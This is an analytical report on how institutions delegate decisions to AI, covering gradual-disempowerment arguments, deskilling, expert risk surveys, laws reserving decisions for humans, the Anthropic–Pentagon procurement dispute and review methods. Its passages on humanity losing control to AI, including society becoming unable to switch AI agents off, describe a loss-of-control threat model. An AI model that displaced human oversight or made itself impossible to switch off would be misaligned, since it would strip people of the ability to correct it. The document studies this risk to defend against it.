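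The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a treaty that banned one Russian missile but not another that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors enforced it by measuring neutrons from the warheads to tell the two apart. They would have nothing comparable to measure in an AI system. They could confirm that an officer signs every strike order, but not that the officer reads the files.

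The game fits some real cases much better than others. High-frequency trading closely matches the part about rivals, since a firm that made a person approve each trade would lose almost every trade to faster firms. It is less clear that the firms would all be better off if they slowed down together. War between well-equipped armies may fit best, because if both sides speed up their targeting, neither gains an advantage, but both check their targets less and have less time to stop a crisis from getting worse.

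Even there, the payoffs depend on how good the delegated decisions are. An army whose software recommends useless or unlawful targets may get a payoff below 3 from delegating. In that case there is no dilemma, though its generals will still delegate if they believe the software gives them an advantage.

Boards and ministries mostly fit this argument badly. Albania has no rival trying to award road contracts faster, and its prime minister wanted AI in procurement to fight corruption. Australia built Robodebt to save money. Both governments could have refused to delegate without a loss comparable to losing a war. In business, the table can also mislead because it leaves out customers. If two banks save money by letting software approve loans and then compete on price, they may earn less while borrowers pay less.

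### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known version of the argument covers society as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing it. They restated the argument in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a position paper for a leading machine-learning conference.

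Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why governments, economies and cultures serve people at all. People steer these systems openly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on people's work, which gives people influence that no law has to grant them. A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs the soldiers to obey, and an employer who treats staff badly may lose them. They think this influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

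If AI does most of the work and thinking, people have less influence over companies and governments. Strikes achieve little if employers don't need the strikers' labour. Human customers matter less to companies if most spending comes from other companies and their AI systems. Citizens can still vote, but a government that doesn't depend on them for taxes, soldiers or clerks has less reason to fear them.

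AI may also act on harmful incentives more effectively than people do. At a website that earns money from outrage, human editors sometimes refuse to run a story, but software that selects stories for clicks would run it. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, because the system only has to be good at what the institution already rewards.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that earn money without workers can spend it on lobbying for rules that favour them. AI could come to produce much of the culture that affects what voters demand. People who wanted to rein in the economy through politics might find that the economy's new owners already had more political influence than they did. Competition would speed this up, because firms and states that kept people in slower roles would fall behind.

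The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks. If people control 90% of an economy worth 100, they have 90. If they later control 10% of an economy worth 2,000, they have 200 and may live better, but they have no say over the other 1,800. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment if whoever directs the 1,800 outbids people for land and energy.

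Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect such a process but do not measure it. Their argument depends heavily on the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need them. The treatment of pensioners is only weak evidence against this claim. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet they keep their votes and many governments treat them generously. But they also have relatives who work, and workers expect to retire.

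Oil states are a closer parallel, since their governments can raise money without taxing citizens heavily. Several are dictatorships, as the theory suggests. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it is still one decades later. Institutions that people build while their government depends on them may therefore survive after it depends on them less. If so, the years before AI can replace most workers matter a great deal, because people can still build such institutions then.

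*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this theory and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because AI needs power stations, chip factories and courts that enforce contracts. If disempowerment damaged these, progress could stall and institutions would need people again. This correction would not happen if people lost influence but the supply of chips and electricity remained intact.

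### How a government could lose the ability to decide

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies the idea to governments around 2049, when Sahoo imagines that AI can match people at most intellectual work. In his account, AI systems that select information favour vivid, short-term crises, and officials keep moving money and staff to deal with them. Human deliberation then begins to look slow and expensive, so institutions bypass it.

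The people who could have given a second opinion then leave. An economist who forecasts banking crises, for example, may quit after yet another emergency interrupts her work. If nobody replaces her, ministers who later doubt the software's forecast have no one to ask. The software also keeps the values that officials built into it, so rules written in 2026 could still guide decisions in 2050, after public opinion has changed. Elections continue, but the representatives mostly approve recommendations they can't examine.

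Sahoo simulated this decline with a set of equations. In the simulation, human capacity fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years when he added procedures for contesting decisions and rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems. He concludes that such measures delay the outcome without preventing it. These figures come from his assumptions, not from data on any government. If officials lost their skills more slowly than he assumes, or regained them more easily, the same equations would presumably give a later date or none.

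Sahoo's starting point is also doubtful. Governments run entirely by people already neglect slow problems in favour of visible ones, and software that estimated the cost of a future flood might help them do better. His own remedies, such as constitutionally protected budgets for long-term work, also require a government that can still choose to adopt them, and such a government is not yet trapped.

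### Deskilling

The claim that people will be unable to take decisions back from AI systems rests partly on deskilling. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers who automate a plant usually leave an operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice at running the plant but has to run it when that is hardest. More reliable machinery makes this worse because the operator takes over less often. Bainbridge also noted that the operators of her day could cope because they had learned by running plants by hand, which their successors would not have done.

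Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the word "enfeeblement" for the wider case of people coming to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. A sensible policy could cause this in a benefits office. Suppose software decides the 95% of claims that are straightforward and staff decide the rest. A new caseworker who would once have learned from 1,000 claims a year now sees 50, all of them hard. She may never learn what a normal claim looks like, which she needs to know to spot an odd one.

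Losing a skill does not always matter. Most people cannot do long division quickly, but they manage well because calculators are reliable and anyone can check one against another. The loss is serious when people need the skill to notice errors or to carry on when the software fails.

Most of this is extrapolation when applied to commanders, directors and ministers. The experiments on automation bias measure what people do with advice in a single session, so they cannot show whether anyone's ability has declined. To measure that, researchers would have to test people on unaided work before they start using the software and again months later, and compare them with colleagues who never had it. This would be possible for caseworkers, because an expert panel could mark their decisions. It would be much harder for decisions to go to war, because leaders make few of them and experts disagree about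 which were right.

Deskilling is therefore a more justified worry for routine work than for rare strategic choices, which nobody gets to practise much. But leaders do get some practice from war games, and they prepare for large decisions by making many small ones. A general who never planned a supply route as a captain may struggle to see why a campaign plan will fail.

### Intuition in command

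Some writers think people will stay indispensable because they have abilities that software lacks. Wood and Rebera make this case for military commanders, citing practical judgement, which they describe as the ability to see what a situation calls for without working through a rule. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss a reason to spare him, such as that he is bathing in a river and poses no danger to anyone that day. Wood and Rebera argue that no developer could train a system on every such factor, and that if these human abilities could be written down as rules, developers would probably have coded them already.

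That last argument is weaker than it looks, because machine-learning systems pick up many patterns that nobody can write down as rules. Software may therefore be able to learn an ability that can't be codified. Human intuition can also be badly wrong, as it was when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. Wood and Rebera make a stronger argument when they say that people, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility for a killing. This remains a reason to have a person decide even if software becomes better than people at judging targets.

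But they also trace good intuition to character, training and experience, and young officers will get less experience if software does the planning.

### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which the survey defined as people delegating key decisions to AI systems, or AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 127 said they had expertise in this one.

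The panel considered five other risks more severe than loss of agency: dangerous capabilities, competition in AI development, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. But it gave every risk on the list a more than 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Loss of agency was not among the five risks that stayed above 10% in that scenario, so the panel's average for it must have been between about 5% and 10%.

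The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or brought about the global collapse of democracy. An expert could arrive at 5% by imagining a few very expensive mistakes by software that people trusted too much, so the figure is not the probability that people will permanently lose control.

The figure may be too high for other reasons. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. But the survey's design may have led it to understate this risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophe caused by a weapon than one caused by gradual social change. And a process that takes 20 years would not reach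 its worst point by 2030.

The experts who commented in writing on loss of agency disagreed about who should prevent it. One held users mainly responsible, since they choose what to delegate. Another held developers responsible, because their designs determine how much choice users have left. A third expected the risk to be "highly neglected" and warned that society might come to depend so heavily on millions of AI agents that it could not switch them off.

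### Delegating decisions while keeping the goals

Optimists reply that giving up decisions can leave people with more control over what they care about. A minister who wants shorter hospital waiting lists doesn't need to choose each patient's appointment. She already relies on officials whose work she cannot check, some of whom have careers to protect or favourite projects. If software follows her aims more faithfully than they do and more patients get treated, she has more control than before.

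Delegation also frees attention for the decisions that need it. Wood and Rebera point out that judgement can be treated as a finite resource. A commander who works out fuel loads all night will judge badly in the morning, when she has to decide whether to attack. On this view, requiring human approval for everything wastes the judgement it is meant to protect.

The reply is convincing when the goal is easy to state and the results are easy to see. The goal for a hospital waiting list is harder to state than it looks. In 100 hours of operating time, surgeons can do 100 one-hour operations or 20 five-hour ones, so if a minister tells software to shorten the list, it will schedule the short operations first. Patients who need long operations may wait for years while the figures improve, because it didn't occur to the minister to say that they mattered.

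People often discover what they want by choosing between actual options. A minister who sees only the length of the waiting list still controls the official goal but no longer sees what it means for patients. She could fix this by regularly checking who is still waiting and overruling the schedule when she dislikes what she finds. So people seem to need at least some involvement in individual decisions to keep control of goals.

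### Why institutions may be slow to delegate

Institutions usually change far more slowly than technology. Factories took decades to reorganise themselves around electric motors. The Pentagon still depends on a targeting database from the 1980s, and Albania's AI procurement system was still in development more than a year after the country gave Diella its title. A better model does little to speed up the work of testing software on an organisation's own records, retraining staff and settling who is liable for mistakes.

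On one view, slow adoption helps the people in charge because they can learn from early failures and correct each step before taking the next. Slow adoption also undermines the claim that rivals will force everyone to adopt AI, since a competitor that needs ten years to reorganise is not an immediate threat.

The argument works best for official systems that need a budget and a contract. But an analyst can start asking a chatbot for recommendations the day she gets access to one, and her superiors may not know. Emergencies can also suddenly speed up adoption. In the war with Iran, US staff didn't have years to find out what Maven failed to check.

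### Accountability and legitimacy

People may also remain decision-makers because others insist on having someone to hold responsible. A family whose house burns down wants to know who approved the wiring. Insurers and courts need a person or a company that can pay, and shareholders want a chief executive they can dismiss. This demand does not depend on people making better decisions than software, so better software need not reduce it. It may even grow, since people are more anxious to know who will answer for a decision when nobody understands it.

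But an institution can meet that demand for accountability just by having a person sign off on decisions. Green's warning about human oversight applies here, because people can be blamed for decisions they cannot control. Accountability protects human judgement only if the people who answer for decisions can refuse them and face worse consequences for approving a bad decision than for delaying a good one.

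Legitimacy is a deeper reason to doubt that people will become irrelevant. People often hold authority for reasons other than skill, whereas the irrelevance argument depends on whoever decides best ending up in charge. Voters don't elect the best economist in the country, and courts pick jurors without testing their ability to weigh evidence. A jury of twelve legal scholars might make fewer mistakes, but many defendants would rather be tried by ordinary citizens. If people accept a decision because of who made it, greater accuracy is not enough for software to replace that person.

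Britain's monarchy shows the limits of this defence. Every act of parliament still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. The crown has kept its formal authority and much of its legitimacy while losing nearly all effective authority over legislation. A future parliament could end up in a similar position, approving bills that software had drafted and assessed. The monarch's power, however, passed to other people, whom voters can remove.

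Juries have kept more than a ceremonial role, partly because jurors hear the evidence themselves, discuss it in private, and don't receive a recommended verdict to sign. If a court gave them a likely verdict from an AI system before they began, they might be much less independent, even though they would be just as legitimate.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether competition leaves organisations room to refuse AI. A trading firm has very little room, while a welfare office has plenty. Pessimists can answer that a welfare office belongs to a state that does have rivals, and that a state which refused AI everywhere might become too poor or weak to protect its choices. However, states can change the terms on which they and their companies compete. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated that pragmatic precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe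 from competition in AI development from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. They evidently thought that competition could be influenced. These are opinions, though, and the survey did not specify which precautions would achieve this.

The two sides also disagree about whether people can still control goals after they give up decisions. Park found that alignment can make a model's recommendations hard to shift. If this holds for the systems institutions buy, a minister could announce a new goal and get much the same advice as before. An institution can test for this before it delegates decisions by changing the goal in a set of old cases and checking whether the recommendations change as they should.

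Whether people can take back the decisions they hand to AI may matter most, because a bad arrangement that they can undo is an ordinary policy failure. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route to permanent disempowerment in which AI gains authority over consequential decisions, people lose meaningful agency, and they then lose every realistic means of getting it back. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. In the Minab and Robodebt cases, people relied on software in ways that did great harm, but neither case shows that they could not have stopped, and Australia ended Robodebt after a court case.

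They also warn that even if AI capabilities grow faster than society's capacity to monitor and interrupt them, this does not in itself show that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may be stronger than is currently needed. There is no agreed measure of AI capabilities or of society's capacity to control them, so the size of any safety margin is unknown.

Taking decisions back from an AI system gets harder as experienced people leave. Suppose an office needs 40 trained caseworkers to do without its software, and each trained person can teach two newcomers over two years. If the office still has five trained people when it decides to take the work back, it will have 15 after two years and 45 after four. If it has only one, it will need eight years. If the last one has retired, nobody can teach newcomers, and the office will have to borrow staff from elsewhere or work out how to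 do the job from old files.

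## Laws and commitments that reserve decisions for people

A government that fears losing control of decisions to AI can make rules that keep people in charge of them. Such rules already cover decisions as different as whether to launch a nuclear weapon and whether to approve a loan. They differ in what they require the person to do, and some are much easier to break unnoticed than others.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Decision it reserves | What the person must do | How a breach could come to light |
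|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pledges | Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states | Using nuclear weapons | Make the decision | Leaks or spying |
| Law of war | States at war and their commanders | None by name | Everything feasible to verify the target | Investigation after an attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | US armed forces | Use of force with autonomous weapons | Exercise "appropriate" judgement | Internal tests and reviews |
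| Article 22, EU data protection regulation | Organisations that handle personal data | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Take a real part, or review the decision on request | Complaints, regulators, courts |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk AI systems | None by name | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Regulators, from December 2027 |

### Nuclear weapons

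Seven states have said that people will keep control of nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The list does not include Israel or North Korea. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define control or provide for inspections.

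Legislation adds little. In December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

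These commitments mostly concern the launch decision, but earlier judgements can influence it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He had no authority to launch, but he influenced what his superiors heard. A government that reserved only the launch decision for people could replace an officer in his role with software without breaking its commitment.

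Suppose that software detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In a tense week, the chance of a real attack on any given day might be one in 10,000. An alarm would then be genuine only about 9% of the time, because false alarms would be far more common than attacks. Even if the decision is left entirely to the president, a president who hears that the system is "99% accurate" may believe the alarm is probably genuine and order a launch within minutes.

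The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. But an officer who forwards the software's assessment without reading it would still count as in the loop. Fujimoto and Benz report that US plans for linking data across the armed forces include nuclear command and communications, and rely on AI to help interpret the combined data.

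A broken pledge could stay secret for years. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information about their systems without agreeing to limits. For example, two governments could tell each other how a warning reaches their leaders. Neither could check the other's description, but each would know what to ask about.

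### The law of war

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. The law of war doesn't require a person to choose each target. But the duty to verify is stricter than a rule that a person must approve each target, because a commander who approves one without any check may violate that duty.

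The difficulty is the word "feasible". *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At ten minutes per target, checking that many would take about 167 people working without a break. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that courts and armies will come to accept less checking as reasonable because everyone works at that speed.

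An army under sudden attack can fairly say it had no time, but that excuse is much weaker when the army chose the pace itself, as the United States did for its opening assault on Iran.

What commanders knew also matters. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a documentary in which a former US intelligence analyst says target records went years without review, although internal rules required a check every three to five years. They argue that commanders should therefore have known that the Minab school might be on the list by mistake. That is hard to show for this building, because the analyst's note about it never reached the main database. But if senior officers knew the whole database was out of date, they had good reason to check every old entry before using it.

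These duties apply whether or not software was involved. Enforcing them usually depends on the state that carried out the attack, because it holds the records. After Minab, the Pentagon did not release its findings.

### Autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve certain weapons before the armed forces develop or field them.

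Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that "appropriate" is a flexible standard and that there is a military reason for the flexibility. A ship's defences may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the captain has to use her judgement earlier, when she decides whether the area is clear enough of airliners to switch the system on. For an attack on a building, most people would expect someone to check the target first. The Pentagon's directive leaves officials to decide what is appropriate in each case, which makes it hard to prove that they got it wrong. The directive is also internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it.

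In May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive had anticipated. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited new capabilities, changing threats and lessons from Iran, which could support either tightening or loosening the standard.

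International talks have produced a timetable but no treaty. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. A month before the conference, 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate one.

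Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The talks are held under a convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. Even a strong treaty might not affect Maven, because a person approves the targets it recommends.

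### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about whether a supplier can reserve decisions for people when the law does not. Anthropic's terms for military customers banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it would probably have needed a leak to learn of a breach.

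In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

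The Pentagon answered that the law already sets the limits and that no company should have a veto over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a ban. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in an operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

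Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to exclude it from contracts. He acted under two separate laws, and courts have since reached opposite results on them.

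The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. The law at issue concerns adversaries who may sabotage or subvert military systems, and the court saw no sign that Anthropic would do so. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about new contract wording that "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with considering the company a threat to national security.

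On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law behind this designation covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and that the majority did not require a bad motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery. But Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the majority held that the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions forever. The dissenting judge thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

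Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals court did not dispute the California court's reading of the first law. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. The California court found retaliation for criticism, while the appeals court concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term.

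On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and warned that companies will stop setting safeguards if each one risks a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings before. The second designation remains in force unless the court intervenes.

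The Pentagon has good reason to object to phoning a company during a battle, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. The objection is much weaker against a limit both sides know in advance, since a buyer who dislikes the limit can go elsewhere, and the California court agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. A designation goes further, because it also keeps the supplier out of other companies' military work.

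Eight other companies have since agreed to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". According to reports cited by Fudan University, under Google's contract its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful operations. Google would have as much trouble as Anthropic finding out what happens on a classified network.

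The dispute also concerned only a narrow range of uses. Anthropic's ban covered weapons that kill without a person's decision, but apparently not software that helps an officer choose targets. Even if Anthropic had won everything it asked for, a commander could still have taken a list of targets that Claude had helped prepare and approved it without checking it.

### A right to a human decision

For civil decisions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies to companies and most public bodies. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point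 of view and contest the decision.

Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a lender can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If a lender ignores this, an applicant can complain to a regulator or sue, and the regulator can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the applicant first has to suspect that nobody properly reviewed the application, which may not be apparent from the refusal letter.

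The EU's highest court closed another gap in the law in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It told her roughly how the scores worked but would not disclose how it weighted the data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

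The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan. If only the refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had nobody to ask about the score, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA claimed it had made no decision.

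The ruling comes close to a legal test of effective authority, because it is based on what actually determines the result rather than on who signs the decision. Such a test is hard to apply. If a bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, it may be following the score blindly, or its staff may have checked each applicant's income and found that most could not afford the loan. To tell which, a court would need to see how the bank treated applicants with low scores but sufficient incomes, or high scores but insufficient incomes.

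A bank could also respond by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random to show that it does not rely on the score, which would improve its figures but not its decisions.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI, such as systems that help to decide on jobs, loans or welfare benefits, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a recommendation, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it.

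For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 also requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The second check adds little if the second reviewer simply trusts the first, as when directors all rely on one summary.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to prepare and regulators time to agree on technical standards, but it also means many organisations will get used to using these systems before anyone can enforce the rules on oversight. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence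 or national security purposes.

### Presence and proof

Most of these rules require a person to be present, make the final decision or be able to intervene, but few require evidence that the person's judgement ever changes a decision. Under Article 14, a benefits office could give its caseworkers a good interface, a training course and a working override button. If the caseworkers then approved all 1,000 recommendations unread, the office's paperwork might look much the same as if they had read every file. Green's warning that oversight rules can make a poor system look acceptable applies here too.

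It is understandable that lawmakers write rules this way, because an inspector can easily check whether a button exists, while good judgement is hard to define in advance. A rule requiring caseworkers to override 5% of recommendations would force them to reject good ones whenever the software was right more than 95% of the time. Article 57 avoids this problem by requiring a specific task, verifying the target. The SCHUFA ruling avoids it with a test of how much the score influenced the result. Neither obliges an institution to show beforehand that its reviewers catch errors.

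Even purely formal responsibility can change how people behave. A commander who knows she will have to answer for a strike has a reason to ask how old the satellite image used to plan it is. Company law relies on the same effect when it keeps directors liable for decisions they based on software.

Aghion and Tirole's model can show how large the effect might be. Take a boss whose subordinate knows the payoffs of the available projects 90% of the time and mostly shares her interests (α = 0.9). If she studies enough to raise her own chance of knowing them by ten percentage points, she gains 0.019B, where B is the value of her favourite project. Suppose also that 5% of the proposals she would sign unread turn out badly, and that each of these brings her a personal penalty of 2B. The same study then also avoids 0.009B in penalties, so its total value rises by almost half, to 0.028B.

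This works only if she has time to study each file and expects the penalty to be enforced. If she has 20 seconds for each file, a heavier penalty will not help her read faster. She may refuse everything to protect herself, or sign and hope the decision is right. If she expects her superiors to keep an investigation secret, the penalty may hardly affect her decision. The incentive is probably weakest for nuclear weapons, since a leader who ordered a launch on bad advice might not survive to be held responsible.

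## Working methods that keep human judgement in the decision

The laws on human oversight mostly leave organisations to work out how a reviewer should reach her own judgement. An organisation can make sure she has the information, time, competence and power to do so, and then test whether she uses them. Most tests of these methods come from medicine or online experiments, so their results apply better to a benefits office, which decides thousands of similar cases, than to a military general staff or a company board.

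### Information

A reviewer needs evidence to check the recommendation against. The simplest way to provide it is to link each important claim to the page, image or record behind it and show the date of that source. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, but explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

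Links help only if they are quick to follow. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out. A director who has to search 300 pages for a sales figure probably won't check it. A link also can't expose an error in the source, as at Minab. Reviewers of high-stakes decisions therefore need a second source that the system doesn't use, such as a new satellite image or a call to a customer.

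A model's answers can change from one run to the next, so an organisation can put the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and show the reviewer every answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how panels of one, three and five AI advisers affected online workers' predictions of people's incomes, reoffending and interest in a second date. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. In two of the three tasks, workers made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one, but five advisers were not clearly better than one in any task.

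When all three AI advisers agreed on a wrong answer about income, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one adviser disagreed with the other two. But with five advisers split three to two, the advice no longer improved accuracy. So it seems worth showing reviewers when the models disagree, though reviewers will need other evidence to settle a close split.

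Models can also miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

This indirectly supports requiring an option from outside the system's list. Before anyone opens the list, a staff member writes down at least one course of action, which can be a compromise or doing nothing. A commander would then have something to compare with the software's five ways to attack.

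### Time

An office can set a minimum review time by asking experienced staff to check a sample of files properly and recording how long each file takes. If a proper check takes 12 minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for files, she can handle 30 a day. The software should stop sending her files after that. A system that produces 300 recommendations a day needs ten reviewers.

An office with 300 files and only three reviewers could slow the system down, or it could have people review 90 files and say openly that software decides the other 210. That seems better than giving each reviewer 100 files and calling all 300 decisions human. In its guidance on recruitment, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, accepts both tools that support human decisions and tools that decide without meaningful human involvement, but employers must apply legal safeguards when they use the second kind.

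*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests a milder measure, adding a click or a disclaimer at critical points. But a click takes only a second, and people are likely to start making it out of habit.

There is little evidence that more time alone improves review. The pathology experts described earlier gave up a right answer for a wrong one about as often under time pressure as without it. A reviewer can also leave a file open, unread, until a minimum review time has passed. The minimum makes a proper check possible, but the office still has to find out whether reviewers carry it out.

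### Competence

Twice a year, staff could decide a batch of closed cases with the system switched off. The office could compare their answers with an expert panel's and with their own earlier results, and so notice any loss of skill before the system fails. A headquarters can run a similar test by planning an exercise with the network down.

Newcomers need to decide ordinary cases as well as hard ones. In the earlier example of a benefits office, software decided the ordinary claims and left a new caseworker with only 50 hard ones a year. The office could also send her 150 ordinary claims, chosen at random. At €20 for each claim decided by hand and 10 cents for each decided by software, this would cost about €3,000 a year per newcomer.

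People who decide claims should probably learn to do it by hand before they see the software's recommendations. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports, from experiments with simulated tissue images, that people can go on making a system's errors after they stop using it. A warning may also help, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that messages stressing the system's mistakes make people less likely to pick up its biases.

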